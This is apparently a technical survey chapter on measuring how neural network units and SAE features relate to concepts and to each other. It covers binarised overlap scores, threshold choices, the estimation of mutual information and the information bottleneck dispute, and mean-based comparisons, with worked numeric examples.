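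A narrower remedy is to remove the tokens that distort the correlation and leave the other values unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues excluded padding, newline and beginning-of-sequence tokens before computing any correlation. This works only for tokens that a researcher can identify as a problem in advance. For the others, one can recompute r without the few tokens that contribute most to it. If r drops sharply, one can usually tell from the text of those tokens whether they were a rare concept or an artefact.

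## Measures that count only whether a unit fires

Clipping limits how much a large activation can count. Binarisation goes further, replacing every activation with 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a well-placed threshold, this avoids both failures in the last section. A shared spike counts as one firing, however large it is, so it can't make two unrelated units look alike. Two perfect detectors of the same rare concept have a correlation of 1 once a threshold separates their firings from the background noise. But someone has to choose the threshold, and binarisation discards any meaning in the strength of a firing.

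### Scores from four counts

Let a be the number of tokens on which a unit fires and a concept is present, b the number on which only the unit fires, c the number on which only the concept is present, and d the number with neither. In the earlier example, where the unit fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens and the concept is also present on 100, these counts are 80, 20, 20 and 9,880.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
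|---|---|---|
| Simple matching (accuracy) | (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) | 0.996 |
| IoU (Jaccard index) | a / (a + b + c) | 0.67 |
| Dice coefficient (F1) | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 0.80 |
| Overlap coefficient | a / min(a + b, a + c) | 0.80 |
| Phi coefficient | (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) | 0.80 |

The same formulas compare two units, with the second unit's firings in place of the concept.

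Accuracy is nearly useless for rare events because d dominates it. A unit that never fires has an accuracy of 0.99 for this concept, since it is correct on all 9,900 tokens that lack the concept. A unit that fires on all 100 concept tokens and 200 others has an accuracy of only 0.98. For the unit that never fires, IoU and F1 are 0, and the overlap and phi coefficients are undefined because their formulas divide by zero.

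All of these measures except accuracy combine precision and recall. The overlap coefficient is the larger of the two, F1 is their harmonic mean, and phi is close to their geometric mean when both events are rare. IoU equals F1/(2 − F1), so IoU and F1 always rank pairs in the same order, but the same cut-off is stricter on IoU. For example, an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67.

None of these measures shows whether a unit is narrower or broader than the concept. Suppose a narrow unit fires on 10 of the 100 concept tokens and nowhere else, while a broad unit fires on all 100 and on 900 other tokens. The narrow unit has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and the broad unit has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1. Both have an IoU of 0.10, an F1 of 0.18 and an overlap coefficient of 1, and their phi coefficients are 0.31 and 0.30. The IoU and phi values are low, but they are the highest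 possible given how often each unit fires and how often the concept occurs. IoU can't exceed the ratio of the smaller of those two frequencies to the larger, and for rare events phi can't exceed roughly the square root of that ratio.

Distinguishing the two cases requires reporting precision and recall separately. For two features in successive layers of a model, these are called sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the fraction of the earlier feature's firings on which the later feature also fires, and necessity is the fraction of the later feature's firings on which the earlier one also fires.

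### Choosing the threshold

The simplest rule counts any activation above zero as a firing. This works for SAE features, but not for a residual-stream dimension that is positive on half of all tokens. A fixed threshold such as 1 excludes weak activations, but it doesn't account for differences in scale between units. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) found in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* that the maximum activations of SAE features vary widely, so one feature might never reach a threshold that another almost always exceeds. They instead count a feature as firing when its activation is at least 20% of its own maximum.

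Another option is to fix the firing rate and set the threshold to match. This rule goes back at least to Network Dissection (2017), which Bau, Zhou and colleagues used to label the units of image classifiers. They set thresholds so that each unit fired at 0.5% of all positions in all images. They then calculated the IoU between those positions and the pixels that people had labelled with a concept, and called the unit a detector if the IoU was above 0.04. This cut-off is stricter than it looks, because a unit that fires on 0.5% of positions can have an IoU of at most 0.1 with a concept that covers 5% of them. A fixed rate also misrepresents very selective units. If a unit really responds on only 0.05% of inputs, nine tenths of its firings under this rule are background.

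The next table applies all four rules to one unit with a maximum activation of 20. The concept is again present on 100 of 10,000 tokens.

| Rule | Threshold | Firings | Firings on the concept | IoU | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 0 | 600 | 96 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Fixed value | 1 | 200 | 90 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 20% of maximum | 4 | 100 | 80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Top 0.5% | 8 | 50 | 45 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

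The IoU for the same unit varies fourfold depending on the threshold rule. The fixed value and the top 0.5% score equally, but one lets in many false positives and the other misses more than half of the concept. The share-of-maximum rule has the highest IoU here, but it brings back the sensitivity to extreme values that binarisation was supposed to remove. One extra token with an activation of 40 would double the threshold to 8 and reduce the IoU to 0.42.

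With labels, one can also try every threshold and keep the best. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, do this to find the SAE feature that best identifies a category, such as words that begin with "a". They choose the feature and its threshold by F1 on half the examples and report F1 on the other half, so a lucky choice doesn't inflate the result.

### Co-occurrence and geometry in Gemma 2

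Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared all five measures in the first table when testing whether features that fire together also have similar directions. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They counted a feature as firing if its activation exceeded 1, and two features as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens.

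They used each measure to cluster the features, without using the features' directions. They then tested how well the clusters matched the geometry, first by comparing them with clusters based on cosine similarity and then by training a classifier to predict a feature's cluster from its direction. Phi gave the best match in both tests, with results 954 and 74 standard deviations above those for randomised data.

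Those large figures show that co-occurrence and geometry are related, but not that phi is much better than the other measures. All five measures found a cluster of features that fire mainly on code and mathematics, so the broadest division in the data did not depend on the choice of measure. With three clusters instead of two, the remaining features mostly split into those that fire on short messages or dialogue and those that fire on long scientific papers.

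Phi's advantage probably comes from its correction for chance, which matters more with blocks than with single tokens. A feature that fires independently on 1% of tokens appears in about 92% of 256-token blocks. Two unrelated features of this kind would have an IoU and an accuracy of about 0.86, but a phi of 0. (Real features tend to fire repeatedly in the same document, so they would appear in fewer blocks.) Common features can therefore look related under IoU merely because they are common. Matching the geometry is only one way to judge a co-occurrence measure, since two features can fire together for good reasons and still point in different directions.

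### Following features from layer to layer

Balcells and colleagues studied how SAE features change between layers of GPT-2 small. Each layer's SAE has 24,576 features, so there are over 6 billion pairs of features from adjacent layers. They scored these pairs by Pearson correlation, IoU, sufficiency and necessity on 10 million tokens.

Pearson correlation identified features that pass from one layer to the next almost unchanged. For instance, a feature for "panic" has a counterpart in each of the first six layers, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 between consecutive layers. IoU was useful for finding groups of related features, including a chain that detects mentions of an important moment and a larger group about C++.

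Using sufficiency and necessity, Balcells and colleagues found combinations of features that the symmetric measures tend to obscure. A feature for the Baltic region and another for places such as Estonia each had a necessity of at least 0.999 for a later feature for mentions of Estonia, which resembles a logical AND. Two features for "Life", one in the names of organisations and the other in terms such as "MetLife" and "Half-Life", each had a sufficiency of at least 0.999 for a general "Life" feature, which resembles an OR. Balcells and colleagues found these combinations easier to interpret than those from Pearson or IoU, but they judged this by inspection rather than with a score.

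High necessity alone doesn't establish that a later feature is an AND of two earlier ones. Suppose the earlier features each fire on 1,000 tokens, fire together on 500, and are both active on all 10 tokens where the later feature fires. Both necessities are 1, but the later feature fires on only 2% of the tokens where both earlier features do. A complete test would also measure this percentage. Similarly, high sufficiency alone doesn't establish an OR, because the later feature may also fire when neither earlier feature does.

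These scores also don't establish that one feature causes another. To test for causal effects, Balcells and colleagues set earlier features to zero and measured the change in later ones, for pairs sampled across the range of each score. Higher scores went with larger effects on average for all four measures, though the relationship was weakest for IoU. Setting a feature to zero can miss real causes, because the later feature may keep firing if another earlier feature also activates it.

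They rejected two other measures. The first, the cosine similarity between the directions of two features, needs no activations, but early results were unpromising, perhaps because the directions a model uses for the same concept can shift from layer to layer. The second, an uncentred version of Pearson's r, skips subtracting the means, which hardly matters on sparse binary data because the means are so small. In the 80-of-100 example, the uncentred version, which is the cosine similarity of the two lists of zeros and ones, is 0.80, while phi is 0.798.

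### How many features disappear?

Balcells and colleagues say that a feature "disappears" if no feature in the next layer has a Pearson correlation of at least 0.95 with it. By that standard, more than half of the features in a layer disappear by the next layer, rising to about 80% in the later layers.

Even two features that fire equally often and always with the same strength must share about 95 of every 100 firings to reach a correlation of 0.95. In the study, a feature for long number sequences has a correlation of 0.82 with a feature for phone numbers in the next layer. The first feature survives at a cut-off of 0.8, but at 0.95 it disappears unless it has a better match elsewhere.

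An experimenter chose the 0.95 cut-off by looking at pairs near a candidate value, judging whether their descriptions meant the same thing, and moving the value up or down until the range was narrow. GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, which were often inaccurate, so the cut-off is less precise than it appears.

SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, so a feature that seems to have disappeared could still be present in the part that the next layer's SAE fails to reconstruct. In a separate test, Balcells and colleagues found no evidence of this, but they counted a feature as gone when its necessity was below 0.4 for every feature in the next layer, so the result doesn't cover all the features that fall short of a 0.95 correlation. The necessity rule also counts a narrow feature as gone if it merges into a broad one, because the narrow feature is active on only a small fraction of the broad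 feature's firings, even if it triggers the broad one every time.

### Rare features and low IoU

A low IoU can mean that two features are unrelated, but rare features easily get low values. If two features fire independently at the same rate p, their expected IoU is about p/(2 − p). At a rate of 1% this is 0.005, and each would have to fire on 18% of tokens to reach 0.1 by chance.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) measured this effect while testing a more compact SAE on Pythia-70M, a small language model. A feature's direction can use all 512 dimensions of the model's vector in an ordinary SAE, but only a fixed number of them, such as 7 or 200, in an Expander SAE. To find out whether this restriction produces different features, Mendoza-Smith compared each Expander feature with the features of ordinary SAEs and called it novel if its highest IoU with any of them was below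 0.1. Any nonzero activation counted as a firing.

With 7 dimensions per feature, 85% of the features were novel. But when Mendoza-Smith replaced each feature's firings with the same number of randomly chosen tokens, 97% fell below the cut-off. With 200 dimensions, the figures were 60% for the real features and 100% for the random ones. The real features therefore overlap with ordinary SAE features more than chance would produce, even though most of them count as novel. (The main text of the paper puts novelty at 7 dimensions above the random baseline, but the appendix figures put it below.)

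Two ordinary SAEs trained from different random seeds are a better comparison because they show how much features vary without any change of design. By the same criterion, 68% of one SAE's features had no match in the other. The share is 17 percentage points higher for the compact SAE with 7 dimensions, which is decent evidence that it finds different features. With 50 dimensions there is no difference, and with 200 the compact SAE has a slightly smaller share of unmatched features than an ordinary SAE trained from a new seed.

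Unequal firing rates can also make a feature look novel. If one feature fires on 0.8% of tokens, and only when another feature that fires on 9% is also active, their IoU is 0.09, which is below the cut-off, but their overlap coefficient is 1. Sufficiency and necessity are therefore worth checking before concluding that a feature has no counterpart.

### Persistence and the cut-off for a match

Peng and colleagues asked whether features found by small SAEs survive in larger ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and a Llama-based model from Nvidia's Nemotron family. They called a feature persistent if every larger SAE had a matching feature with a similarity of at least 0.7.

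For SAEs with 4,096 features, the answer depended somewhat on the kind of similarity:

| Similarity | Gemini | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between feature directions | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| Pearson correlation of activations | 59.7% | 66.4% |

Part of the gap may come from the search, because Peng and colleagues compared all pairs by direction but only a shortlist of pairs by activation. Most of these features persist under both measures. A different random seed made almost no difference, with 72.7% instead of 72.6% for Gemini. Retraining the 4,096-feature SAEs with 128 active features per text instead of 32 lowered persistence by direction more, to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron.

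Peng and colleagues also varied the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8. Its effect on the number of matches depends on how features are paired. Their main rule makes as many one-to-one pairs as possible between two SAEs, so lowering the cut-off can never reduce the number of matches. Under a stricter rule, a pair counts only if neither feature has another partner above the cut-off, so lowering the cut-off can reduce the number. For example, suppose a "music" feature in a small SAE has a similarity of 0.75 with a "music" feature in a larger one and 0.6 with a "jazz" feature. At a cut-off of 0.7 the two "music" features match, but at 0.5 the "jazz" feature is also a candidate, so the pair no longer counts. Neither a high nor a low cut-off is therefore conservative in itself, and a persistence figure can be interpreted only if both the cut-off and the pairing rule are known.

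### Does the strength of a firing matter?

Discarding magnitude can make a feature easier to understand. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a transcoder feature that fires in Python docstrings at the top 70% of its activation strengths and in all sorts of text at lower strengths. A threshold above those weak activations would make the feature look like a clean detector of code documentation.

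To avoid the problem, Quirke and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders whose activations can only be 0 or 1. They had a language model write a description of each feature and use it to predict where the feature fires, and scored the predictions by F1. In SmolLM2-135M, a small model, the binary transcoders matched or beat the ordinary ones at every layer and sparsity level when all features counted equally, but often did worse when features were weighted by how often they fire.

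The reversal came from a few extremely frequent features, which tended to be hard to interpret. The most frequent binary feature in one layer fired on more than half of all tokens, whereas no ordinary feature fired on more than 10%. One such feature can greatly lower an average weighted by firing frequency. For example, if 99 features score 0.9 and each fire on 0.1% of tokens, and one feature scores 0.5 and fires on half of all tokens, the plain average is 0.90 but the weighted average is 0.57.

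The plain average describes a typical feature, and the weighted average describes a typical firing. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the frequent binary features took on information that ordinary features carry in their weak activations. The binary versions also reconstructed the model's activations less accurately. In a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, however, weighting did not reverse the ranking, and the binary transcoder stayed ahead by 0.80 to 0.66 on one version of the test and 0.70 to 0.67 on another.

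Training a binary SAE can move information to other features, whereas applying a threshold to an existing unit discards it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with almost all weights set to zero on Python code, and isolated the few units needed for each of 20 simple tasks. They then restricted each of these units to two values, tuned to preserve performance, and measured how much worse the model did on the task.

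Many tasks still worked when activations were reduced to on or off, which suggests that two states are often enough. The results were noisy, but among models with the same number of nonzero weights, those with more total parameters generally did better. For some units, two states were not enough. In the attention layers, some units had activations that grew steadily through the text, which let the model attend more to recent tokens. Another had three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

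Gao and colleagues worked out how the model produces those levels. One unit detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages its activation over the preceding text, so deeper nesting gives a larger value. If so, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and its errors tracked the size of the activation. The size of this unit's activation therefore affects what the model writes, and no single threshold can capture it. Suppose the unit's values were 0, 1 and 2 on 900, 80 and 20 tokens. A threshold of 0.5 would give an IoU of 1 with being inside any list, but only 0.2 with being inside a nested one. A threshold of 1.5 would swap the two scores. The Pearson correlation between activation and nesting depth would be 1.

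## Mutual information and its estimation

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The relationship between them doesn't have to be linear or even increasing, and mutual information can use any number of activation levels at once, whereas a single threshold separates only two. Applying a reversible function to an activation, such as the logarithm, doesn't change mutual information, so heavy tails are no problem in theory. But researchers have to estimate mutual information from samples, and the estimates can be very sensitive to heavy tails.

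### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable is the uncertainty about its value, measured in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A concept present on 1% of tokens has an entropy of only 0.081 bits, because "absent" is nearly always the right guess.

Mutual information is I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after observing X. It also equals an average of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two outcomes coincide with how often they would do so by chance:

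PMI(x,y) = log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ]

In the earlier example, a unit fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens, a concept is present on 100, and the two coincide on 80. Each joint outcome contributes its PMI times its probability to the mutual information.

| Unit | Concept | Probability | By chance | PMI (bits) | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Present | 0.008 | 0.0001 | 6.32 | 0.0506 |
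| Fires | Absent | 0.002 | 0.0099 | −2.31 | −0.0046 |
| Silent | Present | 0.002 | 0.0099 | −2.31 | −0.0046 |
| Silent | Absent | 0.988 | 0.9801 | 0.01 | 0.0114 |

The contributions add up to 0.053 bits out of a possible 0.081, so the unit removes 65% of the uncertainty about the concept.

### Common features, rare features and sign

Raw mutual information favours common features and concepts because rare ones have little entropy. A perfect detector of a concept present on 1% of tokens scores 0.081 bits. By comparison, if a unit and a concept are each active on half of all tokens but agree on only 70% of tokens, the unit scores 0.119 bits.

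Dividing by an entropy corrects for this, but the choice of entropy can reverse a ranking. The table shows such a reversal for the last section's narrow unit (precision 1, recall 0.1) and broad unit (precision 0.1, recall 1).

| | Narrow unit | Broad unit |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.007 | 0.034 |
| Divided by the concept's entropy | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Divided by the unit's entropy | 0.59 | 0.07 |
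| Divided by the geometric mean of both | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Dividing mutual information by the concept's entropy shows how much of the concept the unit accounts for, which is closer to recall. Dividing by the unit's entropy shows how much of the unit's firing the concept accounts for, which is closer to precision. If a paper reports "normalised mutual information" without a formula, readers can't tell which divisor it used.

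Mutual information also does not depend on the sign of an association. A unit that fires on every token except those with the concept scores 0.081 bits, the same as a perfect detector, although its phi coefficient is −1. This matters mainly for units that fire often. Two units that each fire on 1% of tokens and never fire together have a mutual information of only 0.0001 bits, so a high score between two rarely firing units nearly always means that they fire together.

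PMI does have a sign, but it favours rare events. If two units each fire once in 10,000 tokens, and on the same token, the PMI of their joint firing is 13.3 bits. That is twice the PMI for a perfect detector of the 1% concept, though it is based on a single coincidence. Weighted PMI multiplies PMI by the joint probability, as in the last column of the first table. This gives 0.001 bits for the coincidence and 0.066 bits for the detector. Some scores for explanations of units use this weighting. Normalised PMI divides PMI by −log₂ p(x,y), so its maximum is 1, but a single perfect coincidence still reaches that maximum.

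### Binning a heavy-tailed unit

The formulas above require probabilities of discrete outcomes. For continuous activations, the simplest approach is to group the values into bins and count how many fall in each. The usual default, bins of equal width between the lowest and highest values, fails badly on heavy-tailed data.

Suppose 10,000 activations are near zero except for one at 1,000. With 30 equal-width bins, each bin is about 33 wide, so 9,999 values fall in the lowest bin and one falls in the highest. The binned unit has an entropy of 0.0015 bits. Its mutual information with any other variable can't exceed that, however informative the original activations were.

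The table applies three binning methods to a unit that activates at 10 on the 1% of tokens that contain a concept. The unit's true mutual information with the concept is 0.081 bits or very slightly less in every column.

| Method | Background of normal noise | Same, with one concept-free token at 1,000 | Background of exact zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 equal-width bins | 0.081 | 0.000 | 0.081 |
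| 20 equal-count bins | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0, 0.045 or 0.081 |
| One threshold at 5 | 0.081 | 0.080 | 0.081 |

Increasing the number of equal-width bins to 100 would put an edge between the noise and the concept tokens, and the estimate would recover. But a spike of 10,000 would ruin the estimate again.

Equal-count bins use only the order of the values, so the spike has no effect. But each bin holds 5% of tokens, so the top bin mixes the 100 concept tokens with 400 tokens of noise, which loses nearly half the information.

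Ties at zero make equal-count bins ambiguous. If 99% of the activations are exactly 0, nearly all the bin edges are also 0. Software that merges duplicate edges puts everything into one bin, and the estimate is 0. Breaking ties at random gives 0.045 bits. Breaking them in the order of the text is as misleading as it was for ranks, because two independent units that each fire on 1% of tokens would appear to share about 4 bits. Keeping an extra bin for values near zero, as Li, Yosinski and colleagues did, avoids these problems and recovers the full 0.081 bits here.

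Binarisation handles ties if the threshold is a fixed activation value. A percentile threshold, such as the top 5%, falls at zero for a unit that is active on only 1% of tokens. The binarised unit then fires on 1% of tokens if activations must be above the threshold, or on all tokens if they can equal it. Binarisation can also preserve most of the information. The last section's bracket unit, which has three activation levels, carries 0.54 bits about nesting depth, and a threshold of 0.5 keeps 0.47 bits even though it merges the upper two levels.

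Using more bins inflates the estimate, because chance patterns in a sample are counted as information. With 20 bins per unit and 10,000 tokens, two independent units have an expected estimate of about 0.026 bits, half the score of the good detector in the first table. With two bins per unit, the expected estimate is 0.00007 bits.

The problem becomes severe when estimating the entropy of a whole layer, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of units. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) drew 1,000 samples of up to 20 independent binary variables. The standard estimate, which treats observed frequencies as true probabilities, was already too low at about seven or eight variables. With more variables, almost every sample was unique, so the estimate levelled off near log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, whereas 20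 fair binary variables have an entropy of 20 bits.

### Nearest-neighbour and classifier-based estimates

Nearest-neighbour estimators measure the distance from each data point to its kth closest neighbour, rather than binning the data, and average the logarithms of these distances. Short distances mean the data is concentrated and its entropy is low. A single spike barely changes the average, since a distance of 990 adds only 0.001 bits when averaged over 10,000 tokens.

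Ties are a serious problem because the logarithm of a zero distance is minus infinity. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, added 10⁻¹⁶ to each distance to prevent this. The constant is harmless when ties are few. But if a unit is exactly 0 on 99% of tokens, those tokens would contribute about −53 bits to the estimated entropy, or about −26 bits with a constant of 10⁻⁸, so the estimate would mostly reflect an arbitrary choice of constant.

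A third approach trains a classifier to predict the concept from the activations. Its average log loss on new data, in bits, is at least H(Y|X) in expectation, so H(Y) minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. In the 80-of-100 example, a classifier that gives the concept a probability of 0.8 when the unit fires and 0.002 when it doesn't has a loss of 0.028 bits, so the bound equals the full mutual information of 0.053 bits.

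Estimating mutual information from a classifier's loss works for whole vectors, where binning is infeasible, but it measures only the information that a particular kind of classifier can extract. Rare extreme activations can also distort the estimate. Suppose a logistic classifier learns log-odds equal to the activation minus 7, which separates noise from activations of 10 almost perfectly. If one concept-free token in 10,000 has an activation of 1,000, the classifier's confident error on that token adds 0.14 bits to the average loss, and the estimate becomes negative.

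Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, used a related method on image classifiers. They trained decoders to reconstruct a layer's input from its output and reported the share of variance recovered. In simple cases where they could calculate the true information, the share recovered by an optimal decoder ranked the cases almost exactly as the true information did (a rank correlation of 0.97). The match was less close when the decoder was restricted. The share of variance also gives extra weight to directions with high variance, so a reconstruction could score well by recovering a few huge dimensions and little else.

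### The information bottleneck dispute

The best-known disagreement over an estimator in this field began with *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017), which tested the information bottleneck theory. The theory holds that a good representation keeps only the information in the input that helps predict the output.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks to classify 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes. The neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. At each stage of training, they sorted every neuron's activation into 30 equal-width bins and calculated how much information each layer carried about the input and about the label. Information about the label rose during the first few hundred passes through the data, and then information about the input fell over thousands more. They called this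 second phase compression, attributed it to the randomness of the training algorithm, and argued that it was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the result with the original code, but the compression disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU. They explained why with a single neuron that multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight and applies tanh. Because the input fully determines the activation, the binned estimate of information about the input equals the entropy of the binned activations. With a tiny weight, the activations fall into the two bins on either side of zero, which gives 1 bit. With a weight of 1, they spread across all 30 bins, which gives about 4.9 bits. With a weight of 100, nearly 99% of them fall into the two outermost bins, and the entropy drops to about 1.15 bits. Weights normally grow during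 training, so a tanh network appears to gain information about the input and then compress it. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading out as the weights grow.

When Saxe and colleagues placed narrower bins near −1 and 1, without changing the network, most tanh layers no longer showed compression. At full machine precision, nearly every layer's mutual information with the input stayed at 12 bits, the entropy of 4,096 equally likely inputs, for almost all of training.

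Saxe and colleagues also tested the rest of the theory. Compression still occurred when they removed the randomness from training. Some networks generalised well without compressing, and some tanh networks compressed while overfitting. This is strong evidence against a general link between compression and generalisation. Their finding that ReLU networks do not compress is less secure. It held under binning, a nearest-neighbour estimator and a third method that assumes added noise, but all three depend on the scale of the activations. They showed that shrinking one layer's activations and enlarging the next layer's weights to compensate changes the estimate, even though the network computes the same function.

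*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that the true mutual information with the input cannot fall in a tanh network without noise, because it is infinite if the input is continuous and constant if the input is discrete. The curves in both earlier papers therefore had to reflect something other than the true mutual information.

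They added a small amount of random noise to every neuron, during both training and analysis, so that the mutual information would be finite and could vary. They also built an estimator with a proven error bound. Compression reappeared in the tanh network. Plots of the activations showed inputs of the same class gathering into tight clusters, and the noise made inputs within a cluster indistinguishable. The binned entropy also tracked this clustering, so Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had observed a real change in the network, though not a loss of information.

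Goldfeld and colleagues found little compression with ReLU, but a linear network did compress, so saturation is not the only cause of compression. Constraining the weights to stop tanh neurons from saturating eliminated the compression, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. Doubling the noise from 0.005 to 0.01 left only mild compression, because the noise had already blurred the points within each cluster before they moved together.

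Later studies using different estimators reached different conclusions about compression. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adapted the estimator to the activations in response to the conflicting results for tanh and ReLU. According to Schwartz-Ziv's dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), that line of work found that compression without saturation sometimes happens and depends on the initial weights. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoided choosing bins by using networks whose activations already had limited precision. It found compression only in the last hidden layer with tanh and in no hidden layer with ReLU.

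Nothnagel and Geiger object that limited precision isn't enough for a reliable estimate. A layer of eight neurons with 8-bit activations has about 10¹⁹ possible states, and they calculate that one would need around 10³⁵ samples. This objection is weaker for the toy problem, where an analysis can use all 4,096 inputs rather than a sample. Nothnagel and Geiger instead trained 375 networks with activations of only 0 or 1, and measured layers small enough for their data, usually with ten neurons.

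Most of these networks compressed by at least 25% from their peak, but the peak often came at the first pass, so the original pattern of a rise followed by a fall did not always appear. The link with accuracy was inconsistent. Across 19 combinations of dataset, architecture and layer, lower information about the input went with significantly higher accuracy in four and significantly lower accuracy in twelve, two of which had too many neurons for a reliable estimate. This is partly because the comparison included heavily regularised networks, which can lose useful information as well as irrelevant information.

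More recent evidence for compression comes from language models. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) tracked the OLMo2 models through pretraining. In the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, representations first gained information about the input and the output, then compressed. The 1-billion-parameter model did not show the second phase. Across 47 open models, the ratio of output information to input information had a correlation of 0.52 with benchmark performance.

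Conklin and colleagues' estimator scales each activation vector to length 1, measures its cosine similarity with a set of random directions, and turns the similarities into probabilities. It then averages these probabilities over tokens and calculates the entropy of the result. They claim only that this quantity is comparable between models on the same text, not that it is the true entropy. Outlier dimensions could distort even that comparison. If one dimension grew until it dominated every token's vector, all the vectors would point in nearly the same direction, and all the information estimates would shrink. Repeating the analysis without the largest dimensions would show whether this effect contributes to the compression phase.

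Evidence since 2017 suggests that activations often cluster during training, but that this clustering does not generally explain why networks generalise. We can say whether a particular network "compresses" only after specifying the bin size or noise level.

### Class selectivity and mutual information

The choice of measure mattered less in a study of single units in image classifiers. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important to the network. They set each unit to zero, measured how much the network's performance fell, and compared that drop with the unit's class selectivity, an index based on its mean activation for each class.

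Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a small network trained on handwritten digits and −0.428 in a network trained on CIFAR-10 images. They then repeated the tests with the mutual information between a unit and the class. Mutual information was also a poor predictor of importance overall, although the results were slightly less consistent, with some relationship in the earliest and latest CIFAR-10 layers.

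This was a fairer test than swapping one measure for a similar one, because selectivity and mutual information can disagree sharply. A unit with a little information about many classes has low selectivity but can have high mutual information. Morcos and colleagues compared networks trained with and without batch normalisation, a method that rescales activations during training, and found that units in the normalised networks had lower selectivity and higher mutual information. The choice of measure would therefore reverse a researcher's conclusion about whether batch normalisation makes units more informative about class.

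### Explaining SAE features with mutual information

Mutual information can also help choose words that describe an SAE feature. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares three approaches. One collects the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Another, called VocabProj, takes the words whose output vectors (which the model uses to score possible next words) have the largest dot product with the feature's direction. Frequent words often have long output vectors, so they can top the list for many unrelated features.

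The third approach, MutInfo, penalises words that match every feature equally well. It converts the dot products into two probabilities: the probability of the word given the feature, and the probability of the feature given the word. When a word matches every feature equally well, each feature has a low probability given that word, so the word is a poor explanation for any of them.

The survey's formula multiplies the first probability by the logarithm of the second. Applied literally to a whole vocabulary, it gives irrelevant words nearly the best possible score. The logarithm is never positive, so the best possible score is zero, and an irrelevant word scores close to zero because its first probability is tiny. Dividing the second probability by the feature's overall probability, as in PMI, solves the problem. This invented example has 1,000 equally likely features, and the feature to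 be explained concerns food.

| Word | P(word given feature) | P(feature given word) | Score as printed | Score with the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0.001 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| bread | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Tuesday | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | −0.00001 | −0.000003 |

VocabProj would select "the", the printed formula would select "Tuesday", and the corrected formula would select "bread". Applying the printed formula only to a shortlist of words that already match the feature would also exclude "Tuesday".

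Shu and colleagues cite recent findings that explanations based on output words are more promising for interpreting and controlling what a model writes than explanations based on the texts that activate a feature. Those findings concern output-based methods as a group, so they don't show that MutInfo beats VocabProj. Unlike the other uses of mutual information described here, MutInfo takes its probabilities from the model's weights and the SAE's directions. Because it needs no sample of activations, heavy tails and ties at zero cannot distort it, but it also cannot show which inputs activate the feature.

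## Means, mean differences and mean ablation

Most claims about what a unit responds to are based on comparing its average activation on one kind of input with its average on another. An average is simpler than mutual information because it needs no bins or threshold, only a running total. Researchers also use averages when they remove a unit to find out what it does, because they have to replace its activation with some number. If the unit is sparse, a few inputs determine most of its average, which may or may not be a problem depending on the question.

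### When a mean describes no input

A unit that is 0 on 99% of inputs and 50 on the other 1% has a mean activation of 0.5, a value it never takes. A unit that fires at 5 on 10% of inputs has the same mean, and so does one that is always 0.5. The mean combines how often a unit fires with how strongly it fires, so it can't distinguish these three units.

A single large activation can reverse a comparison of means. Suppose classes A and B have 1,000 inputs each. A unit's activation is 1,000 on one input in A and 0 on the rest, and 0.5 on every input in B. The mean is higher for A (1 versus 0.5), but the median is higher for B (0.5 versus 0). With B as the positive class, the AUROC is 0.999.

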